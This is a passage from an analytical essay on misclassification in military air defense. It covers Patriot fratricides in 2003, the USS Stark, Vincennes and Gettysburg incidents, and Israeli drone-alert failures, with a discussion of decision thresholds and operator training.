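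CNA gives a different account, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as a missile. Narrower criteria might prevent that error, but they might not exclude a false track, which may have the speed and course of a real missile. Preventing that error would require removing the interference or comparing the track with other sensors. It is hard to settle which happened because the battalion's data recorders were not working, according to Riggs (2004) in *Blue On Blue*.

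Riggs had spent weeks with that battalion and describes repeated false missile tracks before and during the war. In Kuwait, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!" as the crew watched what turned out to be a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not pass this on to the units in Kuwait. Riggs says there were hundreds of false tracks in total. If there were 200, and Iraq fired the 15 missiles that CENTCOM counted, about 7% of the missile tracks were real.

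Riggs's Army sources told him that on the screen of another battery, about 100 miles farther south, the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown symbol to a ballistic missile that night. The crew had orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and held fire. The battery near Karbala could have called up the same data, including the target's speed, but its missiles launched before anyone looked. The next day, the Karbala battery saw 15 missiles on its screen at once, had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the British finding that a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado.

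### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers, to review Patriot's performance. The board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles over 30 days, in airspace where coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or about 4,600 for each missile engaged. US batteries also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their 11 engagements were fratricides.

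Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. Those mistakes made up a much larger share of Patriot's shots, because there were so few real targets. The table shows how the share of wrong shots changes with the error rate, for the nine missiles of 2003 and for a hypothetical attack of 900, assuming that Patriot engages every missile.

| Chance of shooting at a friendly flight | Wrong shots in 41,000 flights | Share of shots that are wrong, 9 missiles | Share of shots that are wrong, 900 missiles |
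|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% | 0.01% |

With only nine missiles to shoot at, the system would have needed an error rate about 22 times lower to bring wrong shots down to 1% of all shots. In the heavy attack, the 2003 error rate would have meant one wrong shot in about 450. The system would have shot down two friendly aircraft in either case, but in the heavy attack its automatic mode would have stopped a hundred times as many missiles.

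These rates are rough because they rest on only two events, and the data are compatible with anything from one in 5,700 to one in 170,000. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, which would make the error rate per exposed flight higher. But several batteries could see the same aircraft, each many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 batteries might have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could produce a fratricide.

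The 18% figure also combines two kinds of target with different results. Nine of the ten engagements of targets classified as ballistic missiles were correct, but the one time US batteries fired at a target classified as an anti-radiation missile, they were wrong. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles therefore supports the settings used against them, but not the broad criteria and self-defense rules that led to the loss of the Tornado.

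### For and against the automatic mode

One argument for the automatic mode is its record against ballistic missiles. Using conservative assumptions, the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. No attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board called the missile defense a "substantial success". A miss could have killed many soldiers. Army commanders expected chemical warheads, and Riggs reported that they credited the first intercept with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at one site in Kuwait.

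The first claims of success were open to doubt. After the 1991 war, the Army announced that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they engaged and later reduced the figure to 24 warheads, while a congressional review found good evidence for four at most. In April 2003, the Los Angeles Times found that the only public evidence of an intercept in the new war was a photograph of a recovered Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board's assessment carries more weight because it relied on several other sensors that observed the engagements, though its full report is classified. The Iraqi missiles were also slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight.

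Two reasons favor automation, and only one depends on how many missiles arrive. In a heavy attack, operators cannot keep up with dozens of targets at once. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used the automatic mode, agrees that it is clearly necessary in such attacks, and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause failures. Iraq fired far too few missiles to overwhelm operators in this way, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic setup suited heavy attacks but matched the conditions of 2003 poorly. The second reason is speed, since even a single ballistic missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each step. The automatic mode therefore still had a use in 2003, despite the low number of missiles.

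The Defense Science Board also criticized the information that reached a battery. It found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that the military had never mustered the will to fix it. It also found that the services had no reliable way to combine data from different radars, so that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". Better links would have helped with both losses by giving the batteries more evidence.

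Hawley puts more weight on how the Army prepared its crews. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not include the warnings. The Army relied on its crews to catch the errors without testing whether they could. It trained them in drills and put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry thought the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

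Hawley had warned of most of this in a 1992 paper, and *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, sums up his team's assessment of the losses as "there really were no surprises". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require of the operator. He has a stake in being proved right, and it is easier to warn that operators will trust a machine too much than to predict when they will, but the later inquiries mostly agreed with him.

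The general who commissioned that assessment blamed a "lack of vigilance" among crews and asked how to keep them alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Myths of Automation Part 2* objects that this wording treats the operators as the explanation. The evidence supports this objection, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was alert and did as the Army had taught them. A more vigilant crew with the same training might have fired sooner.

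Having a person approve each shot does not fully solve the problem either. People at two batteries and a command center took part in the decision about the F/A-18, and all of them accepted the computer's label. CNA argues that control over a weapon begins long before the launch. People could have reconsidered placing batteries in the Karbala area, set fixed corridors for returning aircraft, or compared the E-3C's tracks with Patriot's. They had hours or days to make those decisions, while the officer at the command center had seconds.

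### What changed, and whether it worked

The first remedy was the strictest. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that they could engage only when Air Force controllers authorized it, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. The order almost amounted to switching Patriot off. It prevented further fratricides, but it also weakened the defense against ballistic missiles, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more that Patriot would have had to stop. The Air Force still held the units' authority to fire in 2017.

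Other changes were meant to provide better evidence of whether an aircraft was friendly. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors and giving operators more control over the system. In Britain, the head of the air force's Strike Command wanted every aircraft's IFF to be tested by radio after takeoff and cockpits to warn of every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. In 2005, the US Army told MIT Technology Review that it was changing Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, but gave no details.

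The Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, together with a coordination center meant to give the battalion a better view of the airspace. Hawley, whose team took part, found that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The test cannot show whether the software was at fault, because the soldiers had not learned to use it properly and, as Hawley notes, a badly prepared crew's mistakes cannot be separated from the system's. He also reports heavy pressure to approve the software and fix the problems later. The Army's evaluators concluded that the software required more skill than the existing training standard provided.

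In 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before a launch and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question its labels. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved on before they became experts. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no numbers, so we cannot tell whether the error rate fell. As the table above shows, even a large reduction might leave many wrong shots in a war with as few real targets as in 2003.

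## Three US warships: an attack not engaged in 1987, the wrong aircraft fired on in 1988 and 2024

The US Navy made both kinds of error in the Persian Gulf within 14 months. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi jet but held their fire, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an approaching aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy may have overcorrected after the Stark, lowering its threshold for firing and so causing a false alarm, and the official investigations support part of that explanation. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, working with faulty identification equipment, shot down an American jet in the Red Sea. That case has more in common with the Patriot losses of 2003.

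### USS Stark: tracked for 11 minutes

During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Gulf, and the United States kept warships there. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 anti-ship missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, according to *Stark Report*, an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. None was an American warship. Iraq was almost an ally, and US commanders in the Gulf worried about mines and political embarrassments such as shooting down an Iraqi plane.

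The fullest record of the attack is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation of June 1987, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has made public with his opinions blacked out. On the evening of May 17, Stark's crew learned from an American radar plane that an Iraqi Mirage fighter was flying down the Gulf. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer in charge of the combat information center, where the crew tracks threats and directs the fighting, to watch it closely. Stark's own radar picked up the jet at 8:58 p.m., about 70 nautical miles away. Five minutes later, at 43 nautical miles, a radar operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. The officer told him, "No, wait." He expected the jet to fly past, and his team was preparing a routine report on it.

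At 9:05 the Mirage turned toward the ship from 32.5 miles away. The officer noticed the turn at about 9:07, as the pilot was launching his first missile. Stark's crew made its first radio call at about 9:08, as the pilot launched the second. The missiles hit at about 9:09, less than half a minute apart. The crew had followed the jet for 11 minutes without firing.

### Why the Phalanx gun was not in automatic

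Stark carried a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, built to destroy a missile in the last seconds before it hits. Like Patriot, it could fire by itself in automatic mode but needed an operator's order in manual mode. Sharp found that the Phalanx stayed in standby, a lower state of readiness than either mode, throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 8:50 without telling the officer in charge, and a colleague did not send someone to fetch him until 9:04.

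Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Sharp's published findings neither confirm nor contradict this. The policy made sense in a crowded sea where Iraqi jets flew over American ships every day, since the gun could not identify friendly aircraft. But it depended on an alert operator at the console, and it does not explain why the gun was in standby with nobody there.

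The gun's condition was also in doubt. It had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since March 22. Some of them wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area. Brindel had not reported the fault to his superiors because his officers had told him the gun still worked in an override mode and a replacement part was on order. The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was inoperable.

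Even in automatic mode, the Phalanx gun might not have stopped the missiles. They came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's coverage, and Stark never made the turn that would have given the gun a clear field of fire.

False alarms undermined a second safeguard. Stark had a receiver that sounded a tone when it detected the radar of an incoming missile. The operator had switched the tone off, saying later that it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that Pentagon officials were puzzled in the days after the attack by the apparent lack of radar warning. The silenced tone may be part of the explanation, but the operators also saw no missile symbol on their screen, and the receiver's software may have been out of date.

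### Cheap actions need less evidence

Because 330 missions had passed without an attack on an American warship, the crew had good reason not to shoot down a Mirage that was merely approaching, but that record did not justify staying off the radio. Calling the pilot, locking a fire-control radar onto his jet or turning the ship does almost no harm if he is not a threat. Under the rule for the best cut-off, these steps therefore need much weaker evidence than a missile launch does. Stark's officer waited to take them, applying roughly the same standard to them as to a launch.

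Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, metal strips that decoy missiles. The pilot never turned toward the ship. The precautions did no harm, but they may not be why he stayed away, since he may not have intended to attack.

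The rules of engagement already called for this. Under them, a captain had the right and the responsibility to protect his ship and was to take graduated steps as a situation developed. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp judged that the rules were sufficient for Stark to defend itself, but the Navy modified them after the attack.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the revision a year later in his comments on the Vincennes case. He wrote that the new rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice to aviators in the Gulf, warning that aircraft that ignored requests for identification or flew in a threatening manner could be at risk. The Pentagon has deleted most of the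 rules from its published reports, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions line by line, but judging from what is public, the change was mainly one of emphasis.

### USS Vincennes: what Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers able to track many targets at once. On the morning of July 3, 1988, its crew was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, one group of which had fired on the ship's helicopter. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, two missiles from Vincennes hit it.

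Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense published its report as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes matched what the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, remembered.

| | Aegis tapes | Reports by the crew of Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
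| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit | Also a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Not something Aegis could determine | F-14 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending over the last miles, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | Rising to 385 knots | Rising to about 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centerline | Off the centerline, and apparently moving into an attack position |

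All aircraft can give a Mode III reply, but Mode II is military, and the Airbus had no Mode II equipment. Fogarty's explanation is that the sailor who queried the aircraft's IFF selected it on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved toward the ship with the airliner, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airport. Unusual air layers that day carried radio signals much farther than normal, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered the query. The sailor announced an F-14. Another officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

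The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. He repeated this at every gap in the radio traffic, eventually shouting. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out the range, which was falling, and that listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude. Navy medical officers proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure what is happening misreads whatever does not fit. The officer advising Rogers on air defense had the correct altitude on his console but did not look at it. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude.

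The figure of 7,800 feet did come from the data, but the Airbus passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell to the sea. At least one sailor misremembered the reading as coming from before the launch, and it went into the ship's official report that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published when Fogarty's findings came out, showed that Crowe's first public account also had the aircraft diving.

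Patriot's computer mislabeled friendly aircraft in 2003, and its crews accepted the labels. On Vincennes, the crew mislabeled the aircraft even though the ship's Aegis computer had the correct altitude and IFF code. Aegis contributed to the error because its displays made the decisive fact hard to see.

The aircraft's silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. Rogers's crew sent warnings on a military frequency, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and on the international distress frequency to an "unknown aircraft". Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with his climb and two control centers. If he was listening, he might not have known the warnings were for him. Only the last warning, which Sides sent about a minute before the launch, gave the IFF code that he would have recognized as his own.

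### Did Stark make the Navy quicker to fire?

The best evidence that the Stark attack influenced later decisions to fire is that the Navy then plainly told commanders not to wait for the first shot. In April 1988, during a day of fighting with Iran, the crew of USS Wainwright fired on an Iranian F-4 that ignored warnings and kept approaching. Fogarty also listed the Stark incident among 16 grounds for Rogers's decision to fire, and wrote elsewhere that the memory of it was a human factor to consider.

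Rogers's behavior fits less well with the idea that the attack on Stark had made him trigger-happy. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, he told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away, and got approval on condition that he warn it first. At 20 miles his air-defense adviser wanted to shoot, but Rogers held off because the ship had picked up no fighter radar from the aircraft. He fired at about 10 miles, when he was already within range of the missiles that an Iranian fighter might carry. A trigger-happy captain would probably have used the permission he already had. The published part of Rogers's list of reasons does not mention Stark either.

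Other crews under the same rules showed restraint. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although the region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Fogarty's report mentions no missile fired at any of them. On July 3 the captain of Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because it gave off no radar signals and because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying toward his ship.

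The case against the claim also rests on what Rogers believed. His advisers told him during a gun battle that an F-14 was descending toward him at rising speed and not responding. Even the rules in force before the Stark attack would have allowed him to fire on such an aircraft. If he would have held his fire given correct data, the shootdown was a failure of classification, and the threshold for firing mattered little.

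Rogers's superiors disagreed about whether he would have fired without the mistaken F-14 label and report of a descent. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe, defending Rogers, argued that neither error was critical. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", as the crew had labeled it when it left the Iranian coast, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

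This is the strongest evidence for the claim, though Crowe meant it as an excuse. If he was right, the threshold was so low that any aircraft that flew toward the ship from Bandar Abbas during a fight and did not answer was a target. Several airliners left that airport every day, compared with roughly one F-14 patrol a day in the previous week.

Even so, Stark was only one possible cause of a low threshold. The deaths of 37 sailors there made failing to stop an attack seem worse to other captains. Other events made an attack seem more likely: Iranian fighters had flown during the April battle, F-14s had just moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an assault around the July 4 weekend. Both changes lower the best threshold for firing, and a single shot is not enough evidence to separate their effects. Most likely, Stark made American captains readier to fire in general, but the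 false reports mattered more on this occasion.

### Repairs that left the threshold alone

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He wanted altitude shown on the large screens, an IFF query that automatically followed the selected aircraft, and missile exercises in which some drones would fly like airliners. Crowe wanted a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These changes would all improve the evidence or how people handled it.

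Fogarty also proposed a new criterion for classifying aircraft. The United States would tell Iran that its forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposal, preferring to work through the international civil aviation body. Flight 655 would not have met the criterion, because it was cleared only to 14,000 feet for its short flight.

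Fogarty also observed that the Navy's weapons could reach farther, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate. A longer-range missile lets a captain fire earlier, on less evidence, and in the narrow southern Gulf the ship's radar had only minutes to collect evidence.

### USS Gettysburg: two jets taken for cruise missiles

Early on December 22, 2024, an F/A-18F Super Hornet was approaching the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after refueling other jets. Houthi forces had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group, hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen. The pilot saw a missile rise from Gettysburg and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone or missile, but it turned toward him. He and his weapons officer ejected before it hit, and both survived.

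Gettysburg's crew fired a second missile at another Super Hornet, about a minute behind the first. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. On the cruiser, the first jet was labeled as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation, published in December 2025, found the incident entirely avoidable.

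TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that investigators described faults in almost every source that could have shown the jets to be friendly. The IFF system, whose encrypted mode had also worked poorly for Patriot batteries in 2003, had failed repeatedly during the voyage. It showed out-of-date replies, dropped replies in its newest military mode, and did not match replies to tracks from the network that combines radar data from ships and aircraft. Link 16, the data link over which friendly forces share their positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The crew had reduced the ship's main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the early-warning plane overhead was also having problems.

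The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working. A missing reply is evidence of a missile only when the system works. Suppose working equipment gets an answer from 95 of every 100 friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If everything else about a track makes a missile only a tenth as likely as a friendly jet, silence raises the odds to two to one in favor of a missile. With broken equipment, no aircraft's reply is received, so the odds stay at one to ten. A crew unaware of the fault would still act on the two-to-one odds, and could fire on a friendly aircraft even while correctly applying a sensible threshold.

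The reduced radar coverage may have made this worse by leaving less time to watch how each track moved. The second decision to fire was not very independent of the first, because the same faults lay behind both. Two tracks in a row that look like missiles could be two missiles, or they could be friendly aircraft that the identification system fails to recognize.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defense systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that operators have meaningful control of a weapon only if they understand how it makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, know the situation around them, and can question the system's output. Gettysburg's crew lacked at least the first two. The crew itself decided to fire, but without the one fact it needed to judge how much to trust its screens.

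Gettysburg was the group's air-defense commander, yet it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody pressed an objection hard enough. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

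The investigators did not accept the faults as an excuse. TWZ reports that they found the captain's decision wrong, and neither responsible nor prudent, given all the information he could have drawn on, including the state of his own equipment. After Vincennes, Crowe had judged Rogers by what his crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators added that action at several levels could have prevented the decision. The captain had low awareness of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control, and his team could not help him regain it. He lost his command about a month after the incident.

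The IFF fault also affected other ships. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and a second officer described 15 changes to combat training. The second officer said the Navy had worked to get the IFF software fixed but was still reducing a wider backlog of software problems. The Navy has not published how often its ships mistook friendly aircraft for missiles before or after the repairs.

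Friendly fire also destroyed three F-15E fighters over Kuwait and, on December 4, an F-16 during the 2026 war with Iran. Press reports attribute the F-15E losses to fire from another aircraft, and US Central Command says another aircraft also shot down the F-16, so neither case is evidence about the classification software of ground batteries or ships.

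## Israel's drone alerts: aircraft detected but not classed as hostile

Four times between July 2024 and September 2025, the Israeli Air Force detected an attack drone but did not class it as hostile in time, and no siren sounded where the drone hit. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg had made the opposite error, firing on harmless aircraft that they took for attackers. The four drone strikes killed five people. After the second strike, the air force announced that it would sound sirens on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

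### Tel Aviv: operators judged the drone harmless

At 3:12 a.m. on July 19, 2024, a drone hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv and killed a man. The Houthis had launched it from Yemen, and it took a long detour through Egypt before approaching low over the Mediterranean. Within hours the military admitted that it should have shot the drone down (Zitun, *'Bad incident': IDF says drone detected but not shot down*). The air force had tracked it for about six minutes (Fabian, 2024, *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes*). No siren sounded because nobody acted against the drone.

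In *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, Lappin and Binnie quote an air force official who said the drone was "classified as a non-threat target by a human error". He said the air force did not rely on automatic classification, and that its operators interpreted the radar data themselves, discounting friendly and civilian aircraft, birds and clouds.

The operators had some excuse, because most airliners approach Israel from the west, as this drone did, and another drone was coming from the east at about the same time. Campa, Braverman and colleagues (2024), in *Iran Update, July 22, 2024*, report that the drone also used civilian flight corridors and disappeared from Israeli radar. But it was flying much lower than an airliner, and the official conceded that the air force had expected attacks from that direction. The military's spokesman denied that anyone had mistaken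 it for a friendly drone.

The drone's speed did little to distinguish it from other aircraft. Yeshiva World News put it at 80 to 100 knots, about the speed of a small propeller plane or a helicopter. A drone can also turn at any time. A rocket is easier to recognize, and the defense system can calculate its landing point soon after launch, as the BBC's *Drone attack on Israel puts spotlight on Iron Dome's limitations* explains.

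A slow drone leaves more time to decide. People in Tel Aviv have about 90 seconds to reach shelter when a rocket siren sounds, so the operators could have studied the track for four minutes and still given the usual warning. But according to The Jerusalem Post, radars in different sectors covered different parts of the route, and none followed the drone continuously.

The air force first sought better evidence by flying more patrols and, according to Yeshiva World News, doubling the number of radar operators. The IDF (2024), Israel's military, left the public's safety instructions unchanged and warned that its defenses were "not hermetic".

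### Binyamina: a drone presumed to have crashed

On October 13, 2024, a drone launched by Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese group, hit the dining hall of an army training base near Binyamina during dinner, killing four soldiers and wounding 58. The air force had initially classed the drone as hostile. Other forces shot down two drones launched with it, while jets and helicopters chased this one and fired at it twice. Then it vanished from radar, and the air force assumed it had crashed.

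The missing drone flew on for half an hour. Ynet's *This is how the Hezbollah UAV evaded detection, with fatal results* reports that it reappeared on radar for about 90 seconds, as an object that could have been a drone or a flock of birds. Hundreds of low-flying objects were in the air, and nobody connected this one with the missing drone. Police also passed on a civilian's report of a suspicious aircraft near Yokneam, but a helicopter matching the description was flying there at the time. Shoval (2024) reported that the military dismissed a timely warning from residents. Sirens had sounded farther north but not at the base, according to ABC News' *Israel faces a fierce and evasive foe in Hezbollah's drones*.

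The assumption that the drone had crashed caused much of the failure, because it lowered the prior probability that any radar track was the drone. Suppose 300 low-flying objects are on the radar and one of them is a missing drone. If a brief track is three times as likely to come from a drone as from a bird, the chance that it is the drone is about 1%. That is too low to justify firing a missile but may be high enough to justify sounding a siren. If operators believe the drone has crashed into the sea, the same track does little to change their minds.

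The air force changed this assumption the next day. It would now presume that a vanished drone was still flying until there was evidence of a crash, and it would sound sirens over wider areas, as Berman (2024) reported in *Hezbollah UAV that killed 4 dropped off radar, then briefly reappeared*. The military would also lower the bar for an alert "even at the price of more false alarms", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF investigates drone interception failure after Hezbollah attack on Golani base* (2024).

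Nine days later, the air force tracked a drone from the Lebanese border toward Yokneam and sounded sirens in further areas along its projected path, according to Israel Hayom (2024). Under the new policy, people could be told to take shelter even when the drone was not near their town.

### Yavne and Ramon Airport: the old rule persisted

The wider sirens did not help on December 9, 2024, when a drone from Yemen hit the top floor of an apartment building in Yavne, south of Tel Aviv. Nobody was hurt. The air force had noticed a suspicious object near aircraft it had not classed as hostile, and had readied a helicopter and other defenses. It held fire because the object might have been a civilian aircraft and tracking was not continuous, according to Israel National News.

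Holding fire was defensible, but the inquiry found that the air force had failed to sound sirens because it had not classed the drone as hostile, and called this an error. According to the military's statement in i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV*, the air force should warn people widely even when it is unsure whether an aircraft is an enemy. Eight weeks after Binyamina, the air force had widened the area of its sirens, but in at least this case sirens still depended on the aircraft being classed as hostile.

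It happened again nine months later, on September 7, 2025, when a Houthi drone hit the passenger hall of Ramon Airport, near Eilat in the far south. Five people suffered shrapnel injuries and three had panic attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). The air force's systems had detected the drone, but nobody had identified it as hostile, so it triggered neither sirens nor interceptors. The first review found no sign of a technical fault. Officials also said the drone was similar to others the air force had intercepted, according to Ynet's *IDF*.

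The published findings do not specify whether an operator or a computer misclassified the Ramon drone, or whether anyone had doubts about it. This matters because the Yavne inquiry's remedy, sounding sirens in cases of doubt, does nothing when an operator confidently labels a drone harmless. Software may have played a larger part by then. In The Media Line's *Israel Confronts Drone Challenges With AI and Multilayered Defense Strategies* (2024), the analyst Seth Frantzman describes AI in Israel's drone defenses that sorts threats and assists operators.

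The military reported a success rate of more than 98% against about 150 Houthi drones. The strikes on Tel Aviv, Yavne and Ramon alone would make up 2% of that total. If these figures are right, classification errors explain most of the Houthi drones that got through, and better interceptors would have stopped few of them.

### Separate thresholds for sirens and interceptors

Three of the four strikes happened because the air force used one label to decide both whether to shoot at an object and whether to warn the public. When it classed an object as hostile, it could do both, and when it did not, it did neither. A needless siren disturbs and sometimes injures people, but a missile fired at the wrong object can kill everyone on a civilian plane or a friendly one, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

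The rule for the best cut-off gives separate thresholds for sirens and missiles. Suppose a drone strike without warning is 500 times as bad as a needless siren. A siren is then justified whenever the chance that the object is hostile exceeds about 0.2%. If shooting down a civilian plane is ten times as bad as letting a drone through, a missile is justified only above about 91%. An object with a 20% chance of being hostile, which may be roughly how the one near Yavne looked, justifies a siren but not a missile. A single threshold for both would make the air force fire too readily or warn too late.

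Separate thresholds for sirens and for firing also let the air force demand stronger evidence before it fires, because a drone that gets through does less harm once people are in shelters. This gives it time to look at the object again.

The Jerusalem Post's *Why is the air force getting so many false rocket siren alarms?* (January 2025) reported that the air force had considerably lowered its threshold for declaring something a threat and for firing an interceptor, as well as for sounding an alarm. In February 2025, sirens sounded in the southern Golan Heights and interceptors flew toward two suspicious objects in what proved to be a false alarm, according to JNS, an Israel-focused news agency. On September 17, 2026, an interceptor was launched at another probable false target near the Lebanese border, according to Israel National News' *IDF* (2026). Neither report mentions harm to any aircraft,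 but each such launch increases the danger to friendly pilots.

### How many more sirens

Most of the sirens that sounded in Israel in January 2025 were false alarms, according to an analysis by The Jerusalem Post, which attributed them to the lower threshold. Real attacks had also become less frequent because fighting with Hezbollah had subsided, so the share of false sirens would have risen somewhat even if the threshold had stayed the same.

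The quiet front also makes it hard to credit the policy with fewer deaths. Before Binyamina, 221 of the roughly 1,200 drones fired at Israel in the war (18%) had got through. The Jerusalem Post noted that the military could point to the absence of any comparable drone attack since Binyamina. But Hezbollah had launched most of the drones that the policy was designed for, and its launches had largely stopped.

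*Ninety Second Nation* (2026), a letter in an Israeli medical journal, reports more than 60,000 rocket alerts and more than 7,000 drone alerts since October 7, 2023. These figures appear to count each warned area separately, so one drone can produce many alerts. The Jerusalem Post counted 270 sirens and alerts in northern Israel between May 20 and 30, 2026, and explained that a single drone sometimes set off alerts in several areas over ten minutes. Dividing 7,000 alerts by the 1,200 drones fired up to October 2024 gives about six per drone, but that is only a rough ceiling on the average because Israel's enemies have launched many more drones since then.

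None of these counts separates real alerts from false ones or compares the months before and after the change. An audit of the country's air defenses by the State Comptroller of Israel, the government's auditor, might have done so, but the comptroller announced in December 2025 that the report would stay secret on security grounds.

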